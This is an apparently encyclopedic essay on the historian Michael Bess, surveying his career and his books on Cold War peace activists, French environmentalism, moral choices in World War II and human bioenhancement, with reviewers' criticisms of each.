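# Michael Bess: from the history of war, peace and ecology to human enhancement and AI

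## Training and career at Vanderbilt

Michael Bess is an American historian of twentieth- and twenty-first-century Europe who has taught at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee, since 1989. He first studied people who campaigned against nuclear weapons, then French environmentalism and the Second World War. He later wrote two books largely about the future, which is unusual for a historian. On his website, Bess describes his special interest as the interaction between social and cultural processes and technological change, which fits his books better than "Europe" does.

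| Year | Book | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | *Realism, Utopia, and the Mushroom Cloud* | How two writers, a physicist and a social reformer worked for peace during the Cold War |
| 2003 | *The Light-Green Society* | Ecology and technology in France, 1960–2000 |
| 2006 | *Choices Under Fire* | Moral questions of World War II |
| 2015 | *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* | Life in a society that re-engineers human biology |
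| 2022 | *Planet in Peril* | Climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and artificial intelligence |

Historians of technology study where tools and technical systems come from and how they change the societies that adopt them. They also study how politics, money and taste influence which machines people build.

Bess rejects technological determinism, the view that technologies develop by a logic of their own and society can only adapt. If determinists were right, a public debate about whether to allow some genetic change in embryos would be pointless, because the technology would arrive anyway and people would adjust.

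Bioenhancement is the use of drugs, implants, devices or genetic and epigenetic changes to raise human capacities above their usual level. (Epigenetic changes affect how active a gene is without altering the DNA sequence.) Taking a drug to bring a failing memory back to normal is treatment, whereas a healthy student who takes it before an exam is seeking enhancement. In *Michael Bess*, a Vanderbilt University staff profile, Bess calls such practices a form of "human-directed evolution". He expects economic circumstances and cultural preferences to influence them heavily, which repeats his argument against determinism.

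An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A war that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

### Reed, Rome and Portland

Bess came to history through philosophy and newspapers. His bachelor's thesis at Reed College in Oregon, *The Autonomy of Things* (Bess, 1978), examined Hegel's answer to Kant. Kant held that we never know an object as it is in itself. In his view, the senses supply impressions, the mind orders them under its own concepts, and those concepts are valid only within experience. Hegel agreed that the concepts are limited, but thought this was because of what they contain and not, as Kant held, because they are ours.

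Bess explained the difference by saying that Kant begins with the act of knowing and Hegel with a fact. He compared Kant's approach to asking who made a statement and how anyone could make it, and Hegel's to examining the statement itself. Hegel then had to conceive of things as processes rather than as substances with attributes. Bess admitted in his abstract that this step "remains somewhat problematic for me".

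One passage, about the physicist Steven Weinberg, comes closer to his later interests. Weinberg had recently published *The First Three Minutes*, an account of the early universe that ends bleakly, with human life close to farce. Bess cared less about the bleakness than about the confidence behind it. Weinberg seemed to him very sure that physics was describing the universe as it is, with or without observers. Bess sorted scientists by their attitude to their own models: some think the models constitute reality, some think they gradually approximate a world that exists without us, and others hold that no model escapes the subjectivity of whoever conceived it.

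Bess then replied on Kant's behalf that however carefully experimenters try to filter themselves out, they still thought up the experiment, using a language and a discipline they inherited from other people. An undergraduate thesis is limited evidence of a scholar's later direction, but this argument leads easily to studying science and technology as things that particular societies make.

Reed awarded the degree in 1979. *Bess, Michael*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, lists two newspaper jobs after that, as assistant editor at the *Daily American* in Rome in 1979–80 and as a reporter at the *Oregonian* in Portland in 1980. By that autumn he was a graduate student in history at the University of California, Berkeley, though he still did some journalism. He earned a master's degree there in 1983 and a doctorate in 1989.

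### The interview with Michel Foucault

Michel Foucault was a French philosopher and historian who wrote on prisons and sexuality, among other subjects, and held a chair in the "history of systems of thought" at the Collège de France in Paris. Few people at Berkeley knew who he was when he first visited in 1975. Open Culture's *Hear Michel Foucault Deliver His Lecture on “Truth and Subjectivity”* (2013) describes the crowd that came to hear him there in October 1980, when he gave the Howison Lectures, a distinguished series in philosophy. Foucault had chosen a dry title, hoping to keep the crowd small, but the 2,000-seat hall filled so fast that police barred the doors, and a 760-seat overflow room filled almost at once.

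Bess interviewed Foucault about two weeks later, on 3 November. They spoke French, and Bess's English translation came out years later as *Power, Moral Values, and the Intellectual* (Foucault, 1988). The title roughly lists the topics Bess wanted to hear about.

Foucault said that he was a moralist "in a sense", by which he meant that human freedom comes from never accepting anything as definitive or beyond question. His answer on power follows from this. He defined power as anything that tends "to render immobile and untouchable" the things that people offer us as real, true or good. The power of governments, or of social groups that dominate others, was for him only a particular instance of this. On this definition, a theory of madness that no doctor thinks of questioning is a form of power, even if nobody gives orders.

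Morey Farré (2020), in *Foucault in/moralista*, quotes two further answers. In one, Foucault named refusal, curiosity and innovation as the three elements of his morality. He described refusal as declining to accept as self-evident what others propose, curiosity as the need to analyze and know, since we achieve nothing without understanding, and innovation as looking for what nobody has yet thought or imagined.

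In his other answer, Foucault told Bess that it is no longer the role of intellectuals to say what is good. They can offer analyses of reality, which people can use to work out for themselves what is good for them. He made fun of the idea that the good exists in a timeless heaven and that experts can read it there like astrologers. He said that people define, practice and invent the good together.

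A rule against accepting anything as definitive seems to contradict itself, and someone who has to decide whether to bomb a city may want more from a moralist than refusal and curiosity. But the answers give a clear view of what an intellectual should and should not attempt, and Bess's first book would be about four intellectuals with ambitious aims.

Morey Farré connects the interview with a distinction Foucault was drawing in those years between the "universal" intellectual, who speaks for truth in general and offers a vision of the world, and the "specific" intellectual, who takes up political struggles that arise from a particular field of work. Foucault's examples of the specific intellectual included atomic physicists, geneticists, computer specialists and pharmacologists. Bess went on to write about the work of nearly all of these, starting with the physicist Leo Szilard, though this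 overlap doesn't prove that Foucault influenced him. He departed from Foucault on the main point, since his later books pass moral judgments and recommend policies, which is much closer to the role Foucault wanted intellectuals to give up.

Excerpts from the interview appeared on 10 November 1980, a week after the conversation, in an article that Bess wrote for Berkeley's student newspaper, the *Daily Californian*. (Open Culture mistakenly reports that the whole interview appeared there.) The journal *History of the Present* printed the full version in spring 1988. Foucault had died in 1984, so the interview counted as a posthumous publication, and *Dits et écrits*, the standard collection of his shorter writings, omitted it for that reason, according to *Foucault*, a post on the scholar's blog Progressive Geographies. A transcription of the original French has since appeared in a volume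 of the lectures that Foucault gave at Dartmouth College in 1980. The blog rates the interview as minor but interesting. That seems about right for Foucault's work as a whole, though getting the interview was impressive for a graduate student in his first semester or so.

### Posts, grants and prizes

Vanderbilt hired Bess as an assistant professor in 1989, the year he received his doctorate. He became an associate professor in 1996, a full professor in 2004 and Chancellor's Professor of History in 2006. Each of the last two promotions closely followed a book, *The Light-Green Society* in 2003 and *Choices Under Fire* in 2006.

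He still holds the chair. Vanderbilt University's *Faculty*, the history department's list in early 2026, also lists appointments in European studies and in the communication of science and technology. His staff profile names him as associate chair of the department, but the 2026 list does not, so he has probably left that position.

Bess's grants have come from an unusually wide range of sources for a historian of Europe. The Guggenheim Foundation, the American Council of Learned Societies, the Fulbright program and the Woodrow Wilson foundation are standard supporters of scholarship in the humanities. Bess also lists the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, and the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health. *Bess, Michael*, whose list of books stops at 2006, names him as a member of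 the Society for French Historical Studies and the Society for the History of Technology, and also of the Neuroethics Society and the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

Bess has won the Jeffrey Nordhaus Award for undergraduate teaching, the Ellen Gregg Ingalls Award for classroom teaching and the Vanderbilt Chair of Teaching Excellence.

### What he teaches

Bess's courses include surveys of Western civilization since 1700 and Europe since 1900, and he teaches World War II to both undergraduates and graduate students. In his *History 225*, on Europe between 1918 and 1945, students took two exams and wrote two essays, one of them partly about the films of Marcel Pagnol. Students unhappy with an essay grade could try to raise it by reviewing two more films.

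The small honors seminars are more revealing because they show which questions interested Bess years before he wrote about them in a book. *Honors 184-13* (2002) was titled "Subhuman, Superhuman, Robot". It opened with "The Measure of a Man", a *Star Trek* episode about whether an android is a person or property, and Bess asked the class what it would take for a robot to count as a person and whether it could have rights. The students read the roboticist Hans Moravec on machines that transcend the human mind, then Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of such hopes. They also read Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and visited two laboratories.

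The syllabus shows that Bess came to AI earlier than his books alone suggest. It dates from spring 2002, before *The Light-Green Society* came out and twenty years before *Planet in Peril*.

The emphasis had moved to human biology by *Honors 181-39* (2007). Bess described a "convergence of opposites", in which machines approach human abilities while humans become partial artifacts, open to conscious design. He assigned Ramez Naam's book in favor of enhancement, Bill McKibben's book against it, and Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*. Both course descriptions end with what he called "the most practical question of all", namely how much control we have over where science and technology are taking us.

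Each student in this seminar wrote fourteen one-page reviews of classmates' research papers. Together the reviews counted for 28 percent of the grade, more than the first draft of the student's own paper. The last assignment was a page on what the student had learned.

*Honors 182-25* (2012) turned to the more basic questions of what human nature is and how far anyone can change it. The reading included Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate*, on the modern denial of human nature, and Christian Smith's *What Is a Person?* Over about two months, the class also read all of *The Happiness Hypothesis*, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt looks for modern truth in ancient wisdom about living well. The choice of Haidt's book anticipates the courses on human flourishing, or what makes a life well lived, that Bess now teaches to undergraduates and graduate students. Bess also remained interested in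 AI. In November 2022, Vanderbilt University's notice *Michael Bess* (2022) described him as studying the ethical implications of an AI race that was outpacing regulation.

### Books in progress

Bess is drawing on his courses on flourishing for a book, *Strong Seeds: Human Flourishing and the Power of Seemingly Small Acts*, which he says in *Current Book Projects* is at an early stage. The first of its four planned parts is personal, and draws on two millennia of writing about the good life as well as on psychotherapy, mindfulness meditation and gratitude journals. The second is about transcendence, the sense of belonging to some larger purpose, which many people find in religion and others find in pursuits such as environmental activism.

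In the third part, Bess compares the Scandinavian countries with the United States point by point, because Scandinavians report some of the highest life satisfaction in the world. He recognizes that what works there may depend on features peculiar to the region, and he makes this one of the book's questions. In the fourth part, he asks what people owe each other across borders and how much one person can do about war, pandemics or climate disasters.

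He hypothesizes that the four levels support each other, so that people who attend to all of them daily have a better chance of healthy and meaningful lives. He wonders, for instance, how daily meditation might affect the way someone takes part in politics. So far the hypothesis is more a hope than a finding, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

Bess is also working on two other books. *Overflowing Goodness* examines whether a worldwide guaranteed minimum income could remedy poverty. Bess expects AI automation to cause chronic mass unemployment and push many nations to guarantee incomes for their own citizens. These schemes would then attract far more migrants and lead to harsher borders. *What Makes Us Human?*, which he has been working on for many years, is meant to bring together research on human nature from the sciences and the humanities. He plans to end it with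 seven qualities that he thinks set people apart from animals and machines, including creativity, free will, dignity and a "shadow side" of distinctively human failings.

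## Three histories: peace activists, French environmentalism and World War II

Bess's first three books cover subjects that historians usually leave to different specialists. When the third came out, he told the American Booksellers Association in an interview (*Facing the Moral Questions of Global War*) that he chose them because he was interested in "tremendous ruptures in human history" that people would cause by their own choices. Nuclear war and environmental collapse would be such ruptures, and World War II already was one.

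### Four strategies for peace

In *Realism, Utopia, and the Mushroom Cloud* (1993), Bess asked how nuclear weapons had changed the rules of international politics, and whether cooperation could gradually replace coercion as a way of keeping states safe. He compared the careers of four people who agreed on little except their loathing of the "balance of terror", in which each superpower held back from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

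Louise Weiss (1893–1983) was a French journalist who lobbied for the League of Nations between the wars and founded a school in Paris for the scientific study of peace. During the occupation of the city, the Germans burned most of her personal papers. Samuel H. Day Jr., who reviewed *Realism, Utopia, and the Mushroom Cloud* for the magazine *The Progressive*, writes that she came out of the war believing in peace through strength. She wanted a "United States of Europe", a third military superpower that could act independently of Washington and Moscow.

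The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard (1898–1964) thought the two superpowers could keep the peace by themselves if they cooperated. The historian Barton Bernstein recounts in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He helped start the American bomb project and spent his last two decades urging the Americans and Soviets toward diplomacy.

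E. P. Thompson (1924–1993), a British historian, regarded the two blocs themselves as the problem. Through the campaign for European Nuclear Disarmament he tried to get citizens to act together across the East–West divide, and Bess credits him with mobilizing millions. Thompson evidently interested Bess as a fellow historian too, since *E. P. Thompson* (Bess, 1993), an article for the *American Historical Review*, treated him as "the historian as activist". Danilo Dolci (1924–1997), an Italian poet, worked in mafia-dominated parts of Sicily, where he experimented with Gandhian methods of settling conflicts without violence. He hoped that these methods would eventually work worldwide.

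Szilard's case shows how far apart these positions were. In 1958 he drafted a paper, *On the Possibility of a Pax Russo-Americana in a Stable Atomic Stalemate*, which starts from the fact that America and Russia could each destroy the other "to any desired degree". As the title indicates, he was asking whether the two could keep a joint peace on that basis, without first abolishing the bomb. In 1960 he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in New York and urged a direct line between Moscow and Washington, which the two governments set up in 1963.

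The University of Chicago Press's table of contents for *Realism, Utopia, and the Mushroom Cloud* includes the phrase "superpower duopoly" in the entry for Bess's chapter on Szilard. Thompson could hardly have accepted a duopoly, because if the Americans and Soviets managed the world between them, Europe would stay divided and its people would have no say in the weapons on their soil. Szilard's approach needed two governments firmly in control of their own sides, and Thompson's movement was trying to loosen that control.

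Bess calls the boundary between realism and utopianism "problematic". His conclusion, "The Limits of the Possible", takes up three debates: the future of global government, the human capacity for change, and two conceptions of power. The four activists' careers suggest why he found the boundary hard to draw. Weiss was the hardheaded one of the four, yet her European military superpower still doesn't exist, although Europe's economic and political integration went a long way. Thompson's hope of ending the blocs looked unrealistic for most of his life, but the eastern bloc collapsed in 1989, where the book's story ends. Historians still disagree about how much the peace movement contributed to that collapse.

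Reviewers liked the book. Lawrence Wittner, in *Peace and Change*, called it a "powerful, important scholarly work", and Erin McKenna, in *Utopian Studies*, thought readers could turn to the four lives for guidance. Both quotations come from the publisher, which can be expected to choose favourable ones. Day went furthest, writing that Dolci's work in Sicily provided the model for much of what remained of the world's resistance to nuclear weapons.

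The comparison also seems most strained in Dolci's case. A village can refuse to cooperate with a local boss who needs its labor or its silence, but a government with missiles depends far less on the cooperation of the people it threatens, so we couldn't learn much about deterrence from success in Sicily. Dolci would presumably answer that a society has to change before its foreign policy can, which is why the human capacity for change is one of Bess's three debates. But this makes his strategy very slow, and the other three thought a nuclear war might come first.

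### France's half-revolution

Ten years later Bess turned to France, which had a poor reputation among environmentalists. It had built dozens of nuclear reactors and the supersonic Concorde. In 1985 its agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand, killing a photographer, and in 1995 it resumed nuclear tests in Polynesia. Bess thought the picture of an "ungreen" France was too simple. In *The Light-Green Society* (2003), he asked how a country so attached to high technology had also taken up ecology.

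Bess used interviews from the 1990s, newspaper cuttings and the papers of environmental activists, but the French historian François Jarrige (2012), in *Political Ecology in France*, considers the book mainly a synthesis. The book starts in 1945, when France was still largely rural. Governments of both left and right committed to modernization, partly to restore national greatness, and within a few decades the old peasant society had almost vanished. The French were proud of the new machines but mourned the loss of their villages, and Bess argues that environmentalism drew much of its strength from this tension.

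The radical greens of the 1960s and 1970s fought the state electricity company over its reactors and lost. Over the following decades many of them became more moderate, while engineers and officials who had believed in technology above all became more receptive to ecology. Bess calls the outcome a "half-revolution" and a "light-green society", one that adopts environmental measures widely but shallowly and stays consumerist and fond of technology.

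The high-speed train, the TGV, is his best example. Peder Anker (2004), reviewing *The Light-Green Society* for the history of science journal *Isis*, explains that the train gives people an environmentally sound way to travel and appeals to the French enthusiasm for technological wonders. Passengers didn't have to give anything up, because they could travel from Paris to Lyon faster than by car, with less pollution, and feel proud of the engineering. Most of the train's electricity came from the nuclear reactors that the greens had tried to stop.

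"Wide" refers to how many parts of French life the change reached. Bess traces it through shopping, eco-labels, law, several levels of government and factory management. He finds that big corporations, which the greens had long opposed, produced some of environmentalism's first successes. He also finds that activists who distrusted the state ended up enlarging it, because someone had to write and enforce the rules.

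"Shallow" refers to how little of this required people to consume less. Sara Pritchard, in a review quoted in *Bess, Michael*, wrote that the French were pulled between technology and abundance on one side and restraint and tradition on the other, and "opted to do both". Bess concludes that they were using up resources "more quickly than they can be replenished". In 1979, for example, France produced 170 million tonnes of waste, most of which went to incinerators. By 1996 the authorities applied stricter standards, which Bess counts as a major improvement, but the amount of waste had risen to 627 million tonnes. Jarrige adds that it had reached 868 million by 2009.

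For contrast, Bess imagined a dark-green France. The sixth chapter of *The Light-Green Society* is a tour of Vignac, an invented village on the Dordogne in 2020. He based it mainly on the 1999 election platform of the French Green party. Visitors find bicycles everywhere and a hydrogen-powered tractor that drives itself by satellite. Taxes have made private cars too expensive for most people, who borrow public ones. Each person gets one cheap flight a year.

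In the economy Bess describes, people work 25 hours a week, about 37 percent less than the old forty, but take home around 80 percent of their former pay. Bess says pay falls less than hours because rested workers produce more and lower unemployment lets the government cut payroll taxes. An "ecological tax" on fertilizers and farm chemicals pays for subsidies to small farmers, who revive the countryside. France has to break with its trading partners over food tariffs and later compensates them.

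He says he tried to steer between "realism" and "optimism" here, a problem close to that of his first book, which set realism against utopianism. He has Vignac's France phase out nuclear power by 2050, but in exchange it still gets 60 percent of its energy from fossil fuels in 2020. Many greens would dislike that trade, and Bess deserves credit for including it. The real France instead announced new reactors in 2022.

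In the last part of the book, Bess moves from France to nature in general. Early environmentalists wanted to save wild nature, which they saw as wholly separate from human activity. He argues that this idea has become largely untenable, because people now manage even the places they protect. He sides with thinkers such as the historian William Cronon and the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who see nature and culture as intertwined. That view led easily to the question of whether people would also manage their own biology.

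*The Light-Green Society* (2003) won the American Society for Environmental History's George Perkins Marsh Prize in 2004, and the Society for French Historical Studies gave it an honorable mention for another prize. On its page for the book, the University of Chicago Press quotes W. Brian Newsome's judgment that Bess offers "a novel paradigm" for studying environmental policy in France and other industrial countries. Jarrige is less sure about the other countries, because Bess ends up treating light-green society as typical of the whole industrial world without systematically comparing France with Germany or the United States. Without that comparison, readers can't tell which parts of the story are specific to France.

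Jarrige's larger complaint is that Bess is too optimistic. Companies can change their logos and slogans more easily than their factories, and he wonders whether "light green" is just a polite name for greenwashing. He also thinks that talk of a hybrid society hides unequal power by implying that industry and its critics compromised as equals. The objection is fair to the chapters on business but weaker against the book as a whole, since Bess's own assessment of the French environment is fairly gloomy. Jarrige acknowledges this but treats it as a contradiction in the argument, when it seems closer to what Bess meant by "shallow".

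Anker recommends the book but has two objections. The first is that Bess relied heavily on the papers of three activists, Jean Carlier, Jean-Pierre Raffin and Pierre Samuel, and so wrote a history favorable to their point of view, with little about French scientists. The second is that Bess opens with the nuclear tests at Moruroa, an island in French Polynesia, but never examines French colonial policy. Anker asks why so few French environmentalists protested against the tests, and whether the light-green society ever reached Polynesia. He concludes that until someone answers such questions, it is hard to judge whether France is even light green. That goes a little far, since a country can clean up its rivers at home while it behaves badly overseas. But Bess assesses only the French mainland, and a government that moves its dirtiest activity to a colony will look greener there than it is.

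### Moral choices in World War II

*Choices Under Fire* (2006) grew out of a course on World War II that Bess began teaching in 1998. He noticed that students became more attentive whenever he reached a moral controversy. Americans often call the conflict "the good war", and he wanted to know how far it deserved the name. He doesn't dispute that the Allies were right to fight, but he asks whether they always fought morally and what individuals owed each other during the war.

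The book relies on other historians' research and is organized around disputes. Bess contrasts some 500 German police reservists, who killed about 38,000 Jews in Poland within a year, with French villagers who sheltered more than 5,000 refugees, most of them Jewish. The policemen could have asked for other duties, as Jack Brimm notes in *Allied acts in World War II weren't always morally pure* (2006). Bess accepts the alliance with Stalin as unavoidable because the Red Army accounted for four out of five German soldiers killed. He considers the Nuremberg trials victors' justice but thinks they helped make later international courts legitimate.

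Bess gives the most space to the bombing of civilians, roughly 600,000 of whom died in Allied air raids. He calls the drift toward accepting this "moral slippage". He thinks the bombing was indispensable to victory but that some of the late raids were unnecessary. His longest argument is about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Just war theory, which concerns when and how people may fight, forbids intentionally killing civilians. Bess accepts this rule and, by its standard, condemns terror bombing as "utterly barbaric". He notes that by November 1944 the Allies could be fairly sure Hitler would not get an atomic bomb in time, so the most urgent reason for building one had faded. He thinks the United States should have tried a demonstration explosion first, although he is almost certain it would not have made Japan surrender.

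On the other side are the people who would have died if the war had continued. American Heritage's *How Good Was the Good War, Really?* has the fullest summary of Bess's figures. In 1945 between 100,000 and 250,000 Asian noncombatants were dying every month. A naval blockade lasting through 1946, one of the most likely alternatives to the bombs, might have starved as many as ten million Japanese. Even after the surrender, people in Tokyo were living on 800 calories a day in early 1946, and the occupying Americans shipped in 800,000 tons of food. By Bess's most conservative estimate, the bombs saved between 850,000 and 1.8 million lives.

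Historians commonly estimate that the two bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. On Bess's monthly figures, prolonging the war by two weeks to two months would have killed as many noncombatants as the bombs did. This is a powerful argument if Japan would otherwise have fought on for months, as Bess believes. Some historians give more weight to the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima. If that alone would have brought surrender within a few weeks, the bombs saved far fewer lives on balance.

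Bess concludes that dropping the atomic bomb was a "justifiable atrocity", though he is less positive about Nagasaki than about Hiroshima. He expected the left to dislike the word "justifiable" and the right to dislike "atrocity", and he was roughly correct.

In *Not so good war*, the historian Robert Westbrook (2007) calls Bess's argument "quite muddled" because Bess endorses a rule against killing civilians and then does the kind of calculation that the rule is meant to prevent in all but the most extreme circumstances. Westbrook adds that many of the deaths Bess weighs against the killings would have come from continued American attacks on Japanese civilians, which the United States could have chosen not to carry out. In his view, Bess is therefore excusing one avoidable atrocity because it prevented another.

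This objection works for the deaths from bombing and blockade, but not for the deaths in countries that Japan occupied, which American restraint would not have prevented. The phrase "justifiable atrocity" isn't necessarily a contradiction either. Many philosophers think a person can have "dirty hands", meaning that they made the right choice but still wronged its victims. Ted Grimsrud (2009), in *A moral critique of World War II*, reads Bess this way and objects as a pacifist. He finds a series of quandaries with no "anchor points", and thinks any moral account of the war that could still permit nuclear weapons has failed its most important test. R. Werner (2007), in *Review of Choices Under Fire*, highly recommends the book but similarly worries that Bess's taste for moral gray areas may leave morality "too murky to be useful".

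Bess's treatment of the kamikaze pilots strengthens the worry. He calls their suicide attacks "patently immoral" because, in Kant's terms, the pilots failed to treat human life as an end in itself. American Heritage replies that the pilots attacked only military targets and sincerely thought they were saving their country from rape and murder. Westbrook doubts that they understood human life as Kant did. Oddly, Bess applies a strict Kantian rule to men who flew into warships but counts lives when judging the men who bombed a city. His critics didn't find a principle that reconciles the two judgments, though he may have one.

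The British historian Andrew Roberts attacks the book from the other direction in *The Great Escape*, his review for The New York Sun. He accuses Bess of judging the 1940s from the "smug position of the 1970s". He argues that halting the bomb project in November 1944 would have been criminally negligent, because the Germans had yet to launch their Ardennes offensive and their V-2 rockets were still hitting London the following March. Roberts is convincing about the project, but he presents the book as one more indictment of the Allied commanders and doesn't mention that Bess defends the attack on Hiroshima.

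Most other reviewers found the book unsettling and meant this as praise. Jay Freeman, in *Booklist*, called it "fascinating but discomfiting". Antoine Capet, in the History News Network, thought it ambitious and difficult because Bess offers no ready-made answers and shakes many of his readers' certainties. Bess does give a fairly definite answer on the atomic bomb, at least.

American Heritage's reviewer was most skeptical about the lessons Bess drew for the present. Bess believes that total war and, to some degree, the fully sovereign state are things of the past, and that the internationalism of countries like France and Germany is spreading. He chose Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who tried to protect Tutsis during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, as a modern military hero. The reviewer pointed out that Dallaire failed because nobody gave him enough force to stop the killers.

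## The turn to human bioenhancement

Bess began working on enhancement before his book on World War II came out. In May 2005 the National Human Genome Research Institute gave him $75,833 to study human identity. He explained in Vanderbilt University's *NIH's Human Genome Project funds Vanderbilt history professor's research* (2005) that he wanted to compare robots and clones because both "push the limits of traditional concepts of what it means to be human". The institute could fund a historian because the Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget for social and moral questions.

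At that point he was still planning a history. He cared more about how people since the war had argued over sentient computers and designer babies than about whether either was possible. He intended to interview scientists, philosophers, politicians and novelists and to publish *Artificial Persons: Shifting Boundaries of the Human in the Age of Robots and Clones* by 2009. He also thought genetic engineering would significantly alter human beings before anyone built a human-like robot. That order looks doubtful now, since computers converse and reason fluently and genetic engineering has not significantly altered anyone.

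The book appeared six years late, with a different title and largely a different subject. In 2008 Bess was still promising a history of enhancement technologies since World War II, according to the abstract in the American Council of Learned Societies' *Michael D. Bess* (2008). The Guggenheim Foundation's *Michael D. Bess* gives the working title as *Icarus 2.0: Technology, Ethics, and the Quest to Build a Better Human*. But in Vanderbilt University's *Two Vanderbilt professors awarded Guggenheim Fellowships* (2008), Bess spoke of an "epochal shift" as momentous as metal tools or steam power, for which he thought society was dangerously unprepared. This belief probably explains why he wrote about the next fifty years instead of the last fifty.

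His argument for urgency does come from history. *A Historian's Take on the Future* (Bess, 2015) points out that earlier major technological changes took centuries, so people had time to develop new values and habits. Bess expects enhancement to arrive within four or five decades, or a century at most. This contrast is somewhat overstated. He had described how France lost its peasant society within a few decades, and he compares the speed of the coming change to that of computers and the web. People adapted to all of these, though often painfully. The better reason for worry is that enhancement would change the people who have to adapt to it.

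### The Icarus article

Bess first set out his position at length in a January 2008 *Technology and Culture* article, also called "Icarus 2.0". *Article Review*, a student paper by Randazzo, summarizes and criticizes it. Bess's article opens with two patients. Johnny Ray, who was almost completely paralyzed, had a chip in his motor cortex that let him write on a computer screen by thinking. Ashanti DeSilva was born with a severe immune deficiency, and doctors treated her by putting working copies of the faulty gene into her blood cells.

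Both cases are treatment, but Bess argued that the technologies for repairing a body are inseparable from those for improving it, and that once some people upgrade themselves, their colleagues and rivals will feel they have to follow. He thought stopping this would take a "vast, draconian system of surveillance and regulation", and he put more hope in ordinary regulation and an informed public, with the environmental movement as his model.

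Randazzo replies that societies sometimes turn away from a useful technology, as many did from nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. This is a good objection, but France kept building reactors after both accidents. A scare may stop a technology in some countries but not others, which is a problem for anyone who wants worldwide restraint.

### Drugs, implants and genes

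*Our Grandchildren Redesigned* came out in October 2015, and in Britain the following year as *Make Way for the Superhumans*. Bess had spent eleven years on it, according to *“Make Way for the Superhumans” Review* (Moody, 2016) in the London *Times*. Bess assumes that enhancement will almost certainly happen. He divides it into drugs, bioelectronics and genetics, with a chapter on "wild cards" such as nanotechnology and AI.

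Drugs are the part of human bioenhancement that already exists. *Welcome to the Future* (Bess, 2016), an article adapted from the book, describes pills developed for narcolepsy or extreme restlessness that healthy people now take to concentrate. Bess says they work remarkably well at boosting "perceived cognitive ability". The word "perceived" is important, because studies of healthy users have mostly found small effects.

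His main example in bioelectronics is the work of Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California who wanted to build "replacement parts for the brain". Berger's team made a chip that does some of the work of the hippocampus, which helps turn short-term experiences into long-term memories. By 2011 the researchers could switch a live rat's ability to form such memories on and off.

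Bess's example from genetics is the work of the Princeton neuroscientist Joe Tsien, who in 1999 bred mice in which one gene linked to memory was more active than usual. They did five times better than ordinary mice on tests of learning and memory, and Tsien achieved this without fully understanding how a mouse's brain works. Bess concludes that we may eventually be able to alter human intelligence and character too. He says this won't happen soon, and it may take even longer than he suggests, because thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, influence human intelligence.

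Bess is more excited about epigenetic changes, which don't alter the DNA itself. Adults could make such changes at any age, refine them as knowledge improved and undo the ones they regretted. This would avoid one of the main objections to designer babies, which is that they can't consent to their design. He admits that the science is too new for anyone to know how well it will work.

### Modified and unmodified people

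Most of the middle chapters open with a short piece of fiction set around 2050, and Moody describes several. Jed and Francesca send each other memories of eating a pastry in Rome and of holding their newborn daughter. Juan takes tiny doses of drugs to correct every change in his mood. Moody also describes suicidal orangutans with an IQ of 90.

The scenes let Bess raise questions that a survey of the science would miss. In his 2015 essay, for example, he imagines a talented pianist whose parents chose her traits before she was conceived. She might wonder whether her playing is her own achievement or whether they had her designed to love the piano. Nobody chooses their genes or their childhood, and she still had to practice, but Bess is right that her case is different, because ordinary parents who pay for piano lessons can't make their daughter want them.

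Bess most fears a permanent divide. If only the rich can afford the best enhancements, inequality will become part of people's biology. Falling prices might solve that problem, but they wouldn't help people who refuse enhancement for moral or religious reasons. Bess asks whether such people would become like obsolete technologies, outclassed in health, talent and even the ability to communicate. Those who accept enhancement would have to keep upgrading as standards rose, from "Humans 95" to "Humans XP" and beyond. They might also choose such different enhancements that humanity eventually split into several species.

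Discussing films with the historian Peter Kuryla (2016) in *Long May We Run*, Bess explained how large he expects the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people to be. In *Gattaca*, a man without genetic modifications keeps up with an engineered elite through hard work and determination. Bess found this "highly implausible" and preferred *Limitless*, about a drug that makes its users so clever that he thinks they would soon rule the world.

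How serious the divide would be depends on the size of the effect. Beacon Press's page for *Our Grandchildren Redesigned* mentions the rough equivalent of doubling or tripling IQ scores. It isn't clear what that would mean, since IQ measures where someone stands relative to other people. If an enhancement helped about as much as a good school, the divide would be unfair but familiar, and *Gattaca* would be the more realistic film.

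Despite these fears, Bess says in *Bioenhancements* (Bess, 2017) that he avoids an overall "thumbs-up or thumbs-down" and judges each technology separately. His standard is a list of ten "flourishing factors", or ingredients of a good life. A drug could pass this test at one dose and fail at another, so the method suits the subject but is hard to turn into law.

### Channeling a river

Bess recommends that societies accept moderate enhancements and postpone the radical ones until people have had time to judge the consequences. On his page for *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*, he adds that some categories will be dangerous enough to ban. He expects strong pressure against such limits because companies will see large profits, libertarians will defend each person's right to modify their own body, and parents will want the best for their children.

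Bess compares the task to channeling a river, telling Kuryla that we can't stop it from flowing but have some say about its path and where it ends up. He uses the comparison to try to reconcile his confidence that enhancement is coming with his rejection of technological determinism. When Sean Illing of *Vox* asked if the revolution was coming whether we wanted it or not, Bess answered "It is", but immediately distanced himself from writers like the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who say that people must simply adapt.

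The river comparison partly supports the determinists, because it treats the flow itself as a fact of nature. It also understates how far Bess's own policy goes, since people do dam rivers, and banning a category of enhancement is closer to damming a river than to channeling it.

Bess cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as evidence that countries can cooperate on this. Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and later to phase them out. CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In a passage that Kuryla quotes, Bess credits the agreement to "the sheer awfulness of a nightmare scenario". Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty is good evidence that governments can act before the worst has happened.

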